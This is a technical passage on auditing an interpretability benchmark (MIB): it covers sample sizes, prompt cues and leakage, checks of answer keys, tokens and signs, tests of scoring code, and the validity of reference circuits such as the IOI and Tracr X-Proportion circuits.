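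### How many prompts an audit needs

A baseline with no information rarely scores exactly at chance. For n independent prompts and a chance level p, the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With two names to choose between and 1,000 prompts, this is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is 3.8 standard errors from chance and almost certainly reflects a real cue. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 7.1 points, and 56% is less than one standard error from chance. An audit needs about 540 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 56% at the usual 5% significance level.

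MIB's public and private test sets for the colour questions have 50 prompts each. Each question has four choices, so chance is 25%, and the standard error on 50 prompts is 6.1 points. A baseline has to get 19 of the 50 right to be two standard errors above chance, so an audit would more often than not miss a cue that gave the baseline a true accuracy of 35%. Pooling the 260 questions from all the splits reduces the standard error to 2.7 points. If the builder still has the prompt-generation code, it is better to generate a few thousand more prompts and audit those.

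However, these calculations describe the process that produced the prompts, and a fixed test set can be unbalanced by chance. If D happens to be correct on 17 of the 50 questions, that is no evidence of a biased generator, but a component that always favours D still gets 34%, and every leaderboard submission is scored on the same set. In a set this small, the builder should assign the letters as evenly as possible (12 or 13 each) instead of drawing them at random.

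Prompts from the same template are also not independent. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, 100 from each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.05. The variance of the measured accuracy then grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, and the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 168 independent ones. The accuracy of 56% is then only 1.6 standard errors from chance. Adding prompts from the same ten templates would help very little, so a larger sample should come from new templates.

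Running many tests can lead to the opposite error, a false alarm. Four baselines on each of ten templates make 40 tests, and at the 5% level about two will fail by chance in a benchmark with no leak. Requiring a difference of 3.2 standard errors instead of 2 keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 40 tests near 5%. The auditor should choose the baselines and the threshold before looking at the results.

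### Measuring a suspected cue

A failed baseline shows that a shortcut would work, but not that the model takes it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this objection to the work on language inference, arguing that models trained on data with such cues can still take the context into account. Similarly, even if every public IOI prompt puts the recipient second, GPT-2 may not rely on that order.

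The raw value of m(empty) is the first evidence about this. On the Bob sentence, it measures how strongly the model favours John when the deciding name is removed, whereas the baseline's accuracy measures only how often it does. A model that favoured second names by 0.05 on every prompt would fail the baseline check by scoring 100%, but with an m(full) of 4, this would barely change f. An m(empty) of 2 would halve the denominator of f.

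The expected value of m(empty) depends on the counterfactual. It is 0 for the Bob sentence, but roughly −m(full) for the sentence in which John becomes the giver, since Nick is then the right answer. A harness that flagged every m(empty) far from 0 would therefore reject sound pairs. The auditor also has to check each template separately, because values of 2 on one template and −2 on another average to 0. Under mean or zero ablation, the empty circuit doesn't correspond to any real prompt, so m(empty) has no such simple expected value and the auditor has to compare templates with one another.

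To neutralise the order cue, the auditor adds prompts with the first two names swapped. MIB already includes such prompts. One of its eight counterfactuals names John before Nick but keeps Nick as the giver, so the answer is still John. In the running example, m(full) is 4 in the original order and 0 in the swapped order. The effect of order is half the difference, (4 − 0)/2 = 2, and the effect of repetition is the average, (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

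Re-scoring two circuits with the Max and Fred counterfactuals shows how the cue affected the leaderboard. Both circuits recover half of the repetition effect, but only circuit A includes the components that favour second names.

| | m(circuit), original order | f, original order | m(circuit), swapped order | f, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A, with the order components | 3 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.50 |
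| Circuit B, without them | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column averages m over the two orders before computing f. Circuit A appears three times as good as circuit B on the original prompts, but they tie on the balanced prompts. With the Bob sentence as the counterfactual, both would have scored 0.50 from the start.

Any edit to a prompt can change f slightly, so the auditor needs an irrelevant edit for comparison, such as replacing the car dealership with another place. The order cue matters if swapping the names changes f clearly more than replacing the place does. Some edits also break the task. Wang and colleagues found that repeating the recipient's name sometimes made GPT-2 Small name the giver, so a fall in f after such an edit could come from a change in the model's behaviour as well as from the removal of a cue.

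If the cue does matter, the remedy for IOI is simple. *Dataset Release* describes mecha_ioi, a third-party IOI collection whose templates are sorted by name order and include both orders. MIB could get the same balance from its own records. Each record contains eight usable prompts (the clean prompt and the seven counterfactuals that have a correct answer), and the recipient comes second in exactly four of them.

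### Material that the splits share

Searching for identical prompts is the easy part of the last step, and it can find more repeats than expected. One public template reads "Then, Taylor and Richard had a long argument, and afterwards Taylor said to". It has no slot for a place or an object, so only the two names vary. If a split used 40 names, this template could produce 1,560 different prompts, and about 260 of 1,000 random draws would repeat an earlier one. Such repeats reduce the effective size of a split, and they are direct leakage when they occur across splits.

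Templates can be nearly the same without being identical. The opening prompts in the two public IOI files share no template word for word, but one file has a template beginning "Just as" in which the giver "offered" the object, and the other has the same sentence with "handed over". An edge that helps with that sentence's wording will probably help on both versions. The search should therefore also rank pairs of templates by how many words they share, and someone should read the closest pairs.

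The names overlap more. At least 15 first names occur in the opening prompts of both files, along with two places (the terminal and the fairground) and the nail. Mueller and colleagues describe separate names, places and objects for every split. Arad and colleagues claim only that the private test set has names and objects absent from the public training and test sets. If the two files are different splits, this narrower claim fits them better. If one is an earlier release of the other, the overlap is harmless. An auditor could tell which is true if the files recorded their split and version.

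The builder also has to check whether the same problem appears in more than one split under different wordings. MIB has 41,320 addition prompts across its splits, according to Arad and colleagues' figures, and the numbers to be added have at most two digits. There are only 10,000 possible ordered pairs, so each pair occurs about four times on average. If the builder had written every sum in four wordings and then split the prompts at random in MIB's proportions, more than 99% of the test sums would also have occurred in training. Assigning each pair to one split before writing the prompts avoids this. The overlap probably matters less for a circuit, which only selects edges, than for a trained featurizer, which could learn facts about particular sums.

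The search should also cover material outside the benchmark. At least three of the templates in *Dataset Release* also occur in MIB's public files, so anyone who developed a method on that collection has already fitted the method to part of MIB.

### Private test sets and submission limits

MIB guards against tuning mainly with a private test set whose prompts participants never see. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) asked participants to develop their methods on the public validation and test sets, and allowed two leaderboard submissions a week, not counting those that failed the formatting checks. According to the README for the MIB code repository, the same limit applies to each user and is meant to discourage hill-climbing, or adjusting a method until its private score goes up.

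The submission limit slows hill-climbing but doesn't cap it. The shared task was open for about 11 weeks, long enough for one user to make 22 submissions. If someone submitted 22 equally good variants with independent errors, the best would score about 1.9 standard errors above its true level on average. For a featurizer with a true success rate of 80%, that is about 11 percentage points on 50 colour questions and 2.4 on 1,000 addition prompts. The real gain would be smaller, because variants of one method make many of the same errors. But a team could have made more than 22 submissions, because the leaderboard has stayed open since and each member may have a separate allowance. Publishing the number of submissions beside each score would let readers correct for this themselves.

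A private set made by the same generator as the public one also contains the generator's cues. If the private IOI prompts always put the recipient second too, a circuit that relies on order will do equally well on both sets, and the matching scores will look like good generalisation. Outsiders can't check the private set for these cues, but the builder can run the six steps on it and publish the results without releasing any prompts.

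ARC is the weakest case, because its questions were public long before the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) existed. MIB's public files for *arc_challenge* include a training set, a validation set and one test set, but not the private test set. ARC's original 2018 release had 1,172 test questions in its Challenge part and 2,376 in its Easy part. MIB's public and private test sets each have exactly half as many, with 586 questions for Challenge and 1,188 for Easy. The private questions are therefore very probably the other half of the original test set, and anyone could recover them by removing the public half.

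A participant could use the recovered questions to tune a circuit, and the submission limit would not prevent this. The models' training data could also be a source of leakage. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 were released years after ARC, so their training data may include its questions and answers. Since MIB keeps the original four-choice format, a model could have memorised the correct letter. Shuffling the choices tests for this, because a memorised letter is then usually wrong. Memorised answer text is harder to detect, because shuffling doesn't change it. If the counterfactual only reorders or relabels the choices, the memorised text is also the same in both prompts, and the circuit gets no credit for supplying it. The score then measures how the circuit matches an answer to its letter, but not how the model identified the correct answer.

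## Checking answers, tokens and scoring code

Even when prompts have no leakage, scores will be wrong if the harness compares the wrong tokens or has a mistake in its scoring code. Measuring faithfulness is a poor way to detect such errors. Suppose John and Nick are swapped in a random 10% of an IOI answer key. Each of those prompts contributes −m instead of m, so on average m(full), m(circuit) and m(empty) are all multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80, and the faithfulness f does not change.

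Wrong keys that cluster in one kind of prompt can change f a great deal. Suppose half of the prompts come from template A and half from template B, with m(full) = 4 and m(empty) = 0 on both. A circuit that gets m = 4 on A and m = 0 on B has f = 2/4 = 0.50. If the key is inverted on half of B's prompts, the full model's values on B cancel out and its overall average falls to 2. The circuit's average is still 2, so inverting a quarter of all the keys raises f from 0.50 to 1.00.

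A builder therefore has to check the answer keys, tokens and scoring code directly. It makes sense to start with the answer keys, because a mistake in them would invalidate anything learned from running a model.

### Recomputing every answer

For templated prompts, a second program can work out each answer from the template's variables and compare it with the stored key. For IOI it returns the name that fills only one slot, and for arithmetic it does the sum. For a colour question it takes the colour in the opening statement and finds its place among the choices. Someone who hasn't read the generator's code should write this program, since a copy of the generator's logic would repeat its mistakes. Recomputing the answers from the finished prompt text also helps, because it would reveal cases where the generator put the right values in the wrong slots.

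Some answer keys are small enough to test completely. The carry in two-digit addition depends only on the two ones digits, so 100 cases cover every possibility. Running them would expose the mistake in the carry rule printed in the April 2025 text of the MIB paper.

A correct key can still lead to wrong answers if the loader misreads its format. *copycolors mcqa*, a public dataset of colour questions with ten choices each, stores each answer as a position in the list of choices, counting from 0. One question states that gravel is grey. Its first two choices are yellow and grey, and its key is 1, which means grey. A loader that counted from 1 would return yellow. It would return a wrong choice for every question in the excerpt, but the program would not crash because each result would still be one of the listed choices.

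Spelling variants can cause errors when comparing strings. A sister dataset, *copycolors mcqa mib*, has "gray" among the choices for a question about white creams and "grey" in a question about grey rainclouds. If a statement used one spelling and its choices the other, the recomputation would find no answer. If both spellings appeared in one list of choices, the question would have two right answers, and a harness might use one as the contrast for the other.

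The answers to ARC's science questions can't be recomputed from variables, but the builder can match each question to the original release and compare the answer keys. If a counterfactual reorders the choices, the new key should point to the same answer text. Outsiders can run this check too, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark publishes training, validation and test files for ARC's Challenge questions. Agreement with the original release wouldn't show that the original answer was right, so human review should prioritize these questions over the generated ones.

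### One token in context, for every model

A model assigns logits to tokens, so the harness has to turn each answer into a token. In many tokenizers a word's token includes the space before it, so "John" with a leading space and "John" without one are different tokens with different logits. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which explains the gradient-based estimates behind methods like EAP, uses a prompt that ends "John gave the bag to" and writes both possible answers, Mary and John, with a leading space.

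Of the two colour datasets, *copycolors mcqa mib* stores its answer letters with a leading space, which suits a prompt that ends in "Answer:", while *copycolors mcqa* omits the space. A loader written for the first dataset and run on the second would score letters that the model is unlikely to produce, unless the loader added the space itself. The model might still rank the unspaced letters in a sensible order, so m and f could look normal. The easiest symptom to notice is greedy accuracy, which would probably be close to zero.

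The safest test is to encode the prompt alone and then the prompt with its answer attached, rather than encoding the answer by itself. The second sequence should equal the first plus exactly one token, which is the token to score. A prompt that accidentally ends in a space usually fails this test, because the tokenizer merges the space with the answer and changes the end of the prompt.

| What the code does | Token it scores | Result |
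|---|---|---|
| Encodes "John" without a space for GPT-2 | John without a space | m compares tokens the model rarely produces here |
| Encodes " John" for Llama-3.1 and takes the first token, with the start-of-text marker switched on | The start-of-text marker | m = 0 on every prompt |
| Encodes " 42" for Llama-3.1 and takes the first token, with the marker switched off | A space | m = 0 on every sum |
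| Encodes "42" for Gemma-2 and takes the first token, with the marker switched off | The digit 4 | m = 0 whenever the contrast also starts with 4 |

The leading space that IOI needs causes the error in the third row. Llama-3.1's tokenizer doesn't attach spaces to numbers, so a rule that works for names fails for arithmetic. The problem in the fourth row arises because Gemma-2 splits numbers into single digits. Qwen-2.5 does the same, but Llama-3.1 keeps up to three digits together. If the correct and contrast answers were two different two-digit numbers drawn at random, about one pair in ten would share a first digit. Passing a check on one model is therefore little evidence that the others will pass.

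Some tokenizers add the start-of-text marker to the prompt automatically, so a harness that also writes it into the text gives the model two. Other settings omit the marker, and Gemma-2 in particular performs much worse without it. The builder should count the markers in every encoded prompt and check that the clean and counterfactual prompts have the same number, so that they stay aligned.

### Correct and contrast answers that coincide

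Once every answer is a token, the harness should confirm that the correct and contrast tokens differ on every prompt. For example, Mueller and colleagues say that MIB's "Color" counterfactual for the multiple-choice questions changes the answer, but in their published example the key is D both before and after the change. Perhaps the description refers to the colour and the key to the letter, in which case both are correct.

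If the harness took the counterfactual's answer as the contrast, m would be the logit of D minus the logit of D. That is 0 for the full model, the empty circuit and every circuit in between, so f would be 0/0. A batch containing only such pairs would produce an error or a "not a number" value, which some code then replaces with 0. The problem is harder to see in a mixed batch. If the harness averages m before computing f, the zeros shrink all three averages by the same factor, so f doesn't change, although fewer prompts contribute to it. If the harness computes f for each prompt first, f is undefined for every such pair.

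The same pair causes a different problem in the causal variable track. Suppose the harness transplants the position of the right answer from the counterfactual into the clean run and counts D as correct. The model would have answered D without the transplant, so a submission that transplants nothing passes.

In the other example, the Bob sentence, the answer key is −1. If careless code used that as a list index, Bob would replace Nick as the contrast. Invented logits illustrate how much this could matter.

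| | John | Nick | Bob | John minus Nick | John minus Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model on the Nick sentence | 16 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Empty circuit (the Bob sentence) | 14 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Circuit that only lowers Bob | 14 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The circuit in the last row responds to Bob's removal from the sentence but does not distinguish John from Nick. It scores 0 when Nick is the contrast and (8 − 3)/(10 − 3) = 0.71 when Bob is.

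Neither example proves that MIB has a bug. The scoring code may take John and Nick from other fields of the record and never look up the −1, and it may choose some other wrong letter as the contrast for "Color". Passing both records through the actual loader and printing the two tokens it returns for each would show whether this is so. The Bob sentence should return John and Nick, and the colour question should return two different letters. A permanent version of this test would also reject any negative index that the code doesn't explicitly handle.

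### Reading a random sample

A program can only confirm that an answer key follows a given rule, so people should also check whether the rule is wrong, a sentence is ungrammatical, or two choices are equally good. They should read each prompt as the model receives it, decoded from its tokens, and write down their own answer before seeing the key.

If a random sample of 300 items contains no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce such a sample only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). One error in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. For other sample sizes, the bound after a clean sample is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so 50 clean items only rule out rates above about 6%. MIB has 260 colour questions, few enough to read them all.

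The bound holds only if readers catch every error. If they miss one in five, finding no errors in 300 items only gives a bound of about 1.2%. The builder can estimate the miss rate by planting some wrong keys in the sample without telling the readers which they are.

The sample should be random if it is used to estimate an error rate, but a targeted sample is better for finding errors to fix. Prompts that the full model gets wrong are good candidates, because a wrong key causes a correct answer to be marked as a miss. GPT-2 Small misses 8% of MIB's public IOI prompts. For generated data, someone should also read at least one filled-in prompt from each template, which means at least 43 prompts for MIB's IOI generator.

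Two audits from 2026 suggest that well-known benchmarks can have error rates far above 1%. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software and grades each fix by running test cases. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that reject correct solutions. Those problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the finding implies a rate of at least 16% for the whole set. Epoch AI then revised its own FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted one grading fault in selected problems and Epoch AI counted errors across the whole collection.

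Template-based tasks such as IOI should have fewer isolated errors than either, since one simple rule generates every answer key. But a mistake in that rule makes the key wrong for every prompt it covers.

### Sign errors

Flipping the sign of the logit difference leaves f unchanged but can ruin the choice of edges. To estimate the change in m from ablating an edge, EAP multiplies the difference between the edge's counterfactual and clean activations by the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes with that activation:

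score ≈ (counterfactual activation − clean activation) × gradient of m.

If m is the correct logit minus the contrast logit, as in Nanda's example, ablating an edge that helps the model choose John lowers m, so the edge gets a negative score. If m has the opposite sign, as Mueller and colleagues write it, the edge gets a positive score and a harness can keep the highest-scoring edges. A programmer who switched from the second form to the more familiar first one without changing the ranking would make the harness keep the most harmful edges first.

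Suppose a model has four edges that contribute 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.5 to m. Their sum is m(full) = 4, and m(empty) is 0. The harness keeps two edges.

| Ranking rule | Contributions kept with the right sign | f | Contributions kept with the sign flipped | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed score | 3 and 2 | 1.25 | −1.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Largest magnitude | 3 and 2 | 1.25 | 3 and 2 | 1.25 |

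A flipped sign is harmless under the second rule, where only the magnitude of the scores counts. AutoCircuit's *edge attribution patching*, the documentation for a software library's version of EAP, makes this point about its own code. A flipped sign would be a serious mistake in the competition entry described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which gives priority to edges with strong positive scores. The entry also uses bootstrapping, which recomputes the scores on resampled prompts to find edges whose scores are consistent. Bootstrapping would not expose a sign error, because the sign would be flipped in every resample.

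The most direct test is to ablate a few dozen edges one at a time and compare the measured changes in m with the estimates. EAP is an approximation and may get some signs wrong, but the correlation should be clearly positive over a few dozen edges with large scores. A strong negative correlation means a flipped sign. AutoCircuit uses a different check, verifying that its code gives exactly the same output as an equivalent method in the library. This is good at catching slips in one implementation, but two implementations that share a sign convention will agree even if the convention is wrong.

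Competitions need a further test because participants upload edge scores for the harness to rank, and a participant who takes negative to mean helpful can get a terrible CPR with a good method. The harness can score each submission again with all its signs reversed and warn the participant if the reversed version does much better. An unusually bad method could trigger the warning by chance, so the harness shouldn't correct the sign automatically. If the harness ranks by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD, a sign error will also show up as a poor CPR with a normal CMD.

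### Circuits with known scores

Scoring code is easiest to test on circuits whose results follow from the definitions. The full circuit, for example, should give f = 1. This test is informative only if the circuit runs through the ablation code with every edge kept, because a harness that hard-codes f = 1 for the largest size will always pass. Comparing all the output logits with those of the unmodified model is a stricter test, since two errors could cancel in m.

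Under counterfactual ablation, the empty circuit's output logits should match the full model's logits on the counterfactual prompt. A mismatch could mean that the code failed to ablate some edges or paired the prompt with the wrong counterfactual. Small differences are normal when the model runs at low numerical precision, and they should almost disappear when the test is repeated at 32-bit precision. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit's logits should be identical for all prompts that use the same means, because no prompt-specific information remains.

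A third test covers circuits between the empty and full ones. If the builder supplies the clean prompt as its own counterfactual, each ablation replaces a value with itself, so a circuit of any size should reproduce the full model's logits. The test has to compare the logits directly because m(full) equals m(empty), which leaves f undefined.

None of these tests will detect misaligned words. If the clean and counterfactual prompts have the same number of tokens but a name sits one place later in one of them, the full and empty circuits still give the right outputs, and so does a prompt paired with itself. The misalignment would affect only the circuits that the benchmark is meant to score, so the token-by-token comparison of the prompts is still necessary.

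The code that computes CPR and CMD from f doesn't need a model, so it can be tested on made-up curves, each with f = 1 at full size.

| f at the nine smaller sizes | CPR | CMD | CPR if the code omits size 1 | CMD if the code omits size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.749 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.748 | 0.749 | 0.998 | 0.499 |

In the first row, the circuit recovers nothing below full size, so the range from 0.001 to 0.5 adds nothing to CPR and 0.499 to CMD. The last strip, where f rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.5, adds 0.25 to each. CPR and CMD then sum to 0.999, the width of the whole range, as they must for any single curve that never exceeds 1. The third row tests whether the code uses the absolute distance from 1. If it doesn't, CMD comes out as −0.749.

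One more curve is useful because programmers could reasonably score it in different ways. Suppose f is 0.8 at size 0.2 and 1.2 at size 0.5. Averaging the two distances from 1 gives a contribution to CMD of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The exact area between 1 and the straight line joining the points is half of that, 0.03, because the line crosses 1 midway. Code that adds up the signed differences before taking the absolute value gets 0. The builder has to choose one of these methods and state which.

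Mueller and colleagues' random circuits fit the first row of the table well. If f is 0 up to size 0.2 and reaches x at size 0.5, CMD is 0.749 − 0.4x, so a random half of the edges would need to recover only 17% of the behaviour to give their lowest CMD, 0.68. A CMD clearly above 0.75 would be a reason to look at the curve, because f would have to fall below 0 or rise above 2 at some size.

Scores of exactly 0.250 and 0.749 for a submitted method are suspicious. They correspond to recovering precisely nothing at nine different circuit sizes, which real circuits rarely do. A harness that recognised none of the uploaded edge names and silently skipped them would produce the same scores. Naming errors do occur. The code listing of mib-bench, for example, includes a change described as fixing inconsistent variable naming for IOI and RAVEL. The change is in about.py, which probably holds the leaderboard's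 explanatory text, so it may not have altered any scores. But participants could copy names from that text into their submissions, and a harness should reject any name it doesn't recognise.

The scoring code for the causal variable track can also be checked with submissions whose results are known. For the pair "17+25=" and "30+47=", the expected output after transplanting the carry is 32. A submission that transplants nothing leaves the model's answer at 42 and should fail. Transplanting the entire final-layer activation at the last position makes the model answer 77, if it answers the second sum correctly, and should also fail. Running the first submission on the whole test set shows what share of pairs can be passed without finding a variable, including any colour questions whose expected answer stays at D.

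## Checking reference circuits and reference explanations

A program can recompute the right answer to an IOI prompt from the names in the template, but it can't recompute a reference circuit, which lists the edges a method should find, or a reference explanation, which describes in words what a component does. Researchers get these answer keys by running experiments or by training a model to fit them. A key can therefore be right for one kind of ablation or prompt and wrong for another, even if nobody made a mistake, and checking it requires running experiments again.

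### Scoring overlap with a reference circuit

Precision is the share of a submitted circuit's edges that belong to the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's edges that the submitted circuit contains. Suppose a model has ten edges, four of them in the reference, and a method ranks those four in places 1, 2, 4 and 7. A circuit made of the top four edges includes three of them, so precision and recall are both 0.75. Extending the circuit to the top seven edges includes all four, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 4/7, or about 0.57.

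AUROC needs no cut-off because it compares every true edge with every false one, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here. The true edges in places 1, 2, 4 and 7 rank above 6, 6, 5 and 3 false edges, so AUROC is 20/24 = 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scored against inverted labels gets 0. Overlap scoring can therefore reveal an inverted key, but faithfulness scoring can't.

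A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable circuit. If a model has 1,000 edges and the ten true ones rank 11th to 20th, each true edge ranks above 980 of the 990 false edges, so AUROC is 0.99. Yet none of the top ten edges is true. A benchmark with a small reference circuit should also report precision over the top k edges, where k is the number of edges in the reference.

### The disputed edge in X-Proportion

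One wrong label in a small reference can make a sound method look faulty. This happened with the model mentioned earlier, which Tracr compiled from a program called X-Proportion and which outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's head. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head.

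As described earlier, the head uses only the positions of the characters from this edge, so the edge matters under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation. Conmy and colleagues, who used the model in 2023 to test three discovery methods, had put the edge in the reference, even though all three methods used counterfactual ablation or approximated it:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time.
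- Subnetwork probing learns which components it can ablate while keeping the output close to the original.
- Head importance scoring estimates the effect of ablation from gradients.

A simplified count, with one edge between each pair of components, illustrates the cost of the mismatch.

| Edge | Matters under zero ablation | Matters under counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | yes | yes |
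| MLP to head | yes | yes |
| Head to output | yes | yes |
| Input to head | yes | no |
| Input to output | no | no |
| MLP to output | no | no |

A sound method that uses counterfactual ablation ranks the first three edges at the top and gives the other three a score of 0. The zero-ablation reference has four true edges, so there are eight pairs of a true edge and a false one. The method scores the true edge higher in six of these pairs and ties in two, which gives an AUROC of 0.88 if ties get half credit and 0.75 if they get none. Against the counterfactual reference, it scores the true edge higher in all nine pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

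*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* also reports perfect recovery with a matching reference for a second compiled program, Reverse. For subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, the researchers changed the reference and also switched from scoring components to scoring edges. The earlier code had included every edge between two important components, which can put edges in the wrong order because two components can both matter while the edge between them does not. ACDC had always ablated edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the old reference was at fault.

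The evidence for changing the answer key doesn't depend on the methods that failed against it, because anyone can read the program and see that the head uses only positions from this edge. A model trained in the ordinary way has no such program, and its reference circuit depends on experiments that used a particular ablation. The harness should store that ablation with the reference and compute overlap only for methods that used the same one, unless the builder has checked that the reference also holds under the other method's ablation.

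The best-known reference circuit is Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested it on 10,000 samples. They replaced one component's activation at a time with its value on another input and recorded how often the model's output was then wrong. The average was 2.8% for heads in the circuit and 0.9% for components outside it, but some components outside had larger effects than some inside. Replacing the activation of the first MLP block, which the reference omits because Wang and colleagues did not study it, made the output wrong 99.9% of the time. The block may do general processing that every task needs, but a method that ranks its edges highly has found a real effect and still gets a lower precision score.

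### Training a model to contain a known circuit

Compiled models have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them may not work on an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small models to contain circuits chosen in advance. Of these, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified IOI circuit.

They started from interchange intervention training, an existing technique. The researcher assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, the code replaces one step's value in the program with its value on another input, makes the same replacement in the assigned component, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ. This trains the assigned components to compute their steps but does not constrain the other components.

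Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. In the network, one assigned component outputs 3x + 2, while one unassigned component adds x and another subtracts it. The unassigned components cancel out, so the network passes every test on the assigned component. But if the value of one unassigned component is replaced with its value from a different input, the output changes. That component would still be marked irrelevant in the answer key, and a discovery method would lose points for finding it.

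The stricter training method that Gupta and colleagues introduced replaces the activation of an unassigned component and adds a penalty if the network's output is no longer correct. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of replacement gave the right output on 100% of the validation data.

They then tested the components one at a time, as they had done for GPT-2. In the IOI model, replacing a component in the circuit changed the answer in at least 48% of trials, and replacing one outside it did so in at most 0.1%. In models trained without the strict penalty, some components outside the circuit had much larger effects. The checks are less reassuring for four of the other models.

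| Program | Effect of components in the circuit | Largest effect outside it | Largest effect outside it, zero ablation | Accuracy with everything outside mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x so far | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Copy the input | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

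The second and third columns use counterfactual ablation, which matches the training. Mean ablation gives similar results, but under zero ablation some components outside the circuit have large effects. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Scoring zero-ablation methods against these references would repeat the X-Proportion mistake.

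The last column is more worrying because it shows that outside components that are harmless one at a time can matter a great deal when the code ablates them together, as a faithfulness test does. The first program's accuracy of 0 is partly due to a strict tolerance of 0.05, and it rises to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25. But the correct output is a share between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once pushes the activations outside their usual range. They trained 69 later models with random sets of unassigned components replaced together, to stop some of them from acting as backups for others.

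The copying program has the opposite problem. At least one component in its reference circuit had an effect of 0.00, so a method could lose recall by correctly leaving it out. A builder who adopts a trained model should therefore check the listed components as well as the unlisted ones. If the score is over edges, the builder should also test edges separately, because Gupta and colleagues trained and checked whole components.

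### An AUROC below chance

Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model, following this method closely, and reported each discovery method's AUROC over the model's edges. Some of the scores show an odd pattern.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 |
| NAP (EAP's counterpart for components) | 0.30 |
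| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching ablates each edge in turn and measures the change in m. EAP only estimates that change from gradients, yet it scores far higher. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating several edges together. They add that UGS, which considers many edges at once, was not the best performer either, with a score of 0.74.

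Neither explanation seems sufficient. Having too few examples adds noise, which usually pulls AUROC towards 0.5 rather than down to 0.28. EAP also scores each edge separately, so that limitation alone can't explain the gap between the two methods.

A random ranking can also score above or below 0.5 by chance. With a true edges and b false edges, the standard deviation of its AUROC is √((a + b + 1)/(12ab)). A model with six layers, each with four heads and an MLP block, has 1,108 possible edges if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately. The next table assumes that the random score is an average over three seeds, like Mueller and colleagues' other random scores.

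| True edges | Standard deviation of one ranking | Random circuits (0.44) | Exact patching (0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.092 | 1.1 standard errors below 0.5 | 2.4 standard deviations below 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.053 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 3.4 | 7.3 |

A score of 0.44 is unremarkable for random circuits if the reference has only about ten edges, but if it has a hundred, the builder should look for a fault in the scoring code. A score of 0.28 is hard to attribute to luck in any of the three rows, although a real method's edge scores are less independent than random ones because edges that share a component tend to score high or low together. The gap of 0.05 between the two versions of EAP could easily be noise.

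The labels are unlikely to have been inverted for every method, because eight of the ten discovery methods score at least 0.62 and all eight would then be worse than chance. An inverted sign in the exact patching scores is more plausible. Reversing that ranking would turn its 0.28 into 0.72, almost exactly EAP's 0.73, but the match is weak evidence because reversing any ranking turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. Exact patching also gets a CPR of 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2, which would be very hard to reach if it kept the most harmful edges first, so a sign error would have to be confined to the code for the known-circuit model.

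Four tests would separate the possible causes.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the reference itself, with 1 for each true edge and 0 for the rest | AUROC is 0 | Inverted labels |
| | AUROC is between 0 and 1 | Edge names that don't match |
| Ablate some of the edges with large scores and compare the sign of each change in m with the sign of the score | The signs disagree with the ranking rule | Inverted scores |
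| Repeat the method on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, with several samples of each size | AUROC climbs above 0.5 | Too few examples |
| Ablate the lowest-ranked true edges one at a time, then together | They matter only together | The method, because it scores edges alone |
| | They never matter | The reference circuit |

The auditor should also compute the AUROC with the edges ranked by magnitude instead of signed score. The known circuit may contain edges that work against the correct answer, and a signed ranking puts those at the bottom even if every sign is right. A much higher AUROC under the magnitude ranking would point to such edges or to an inverted sign, and the second test in the table would distinguish the two.

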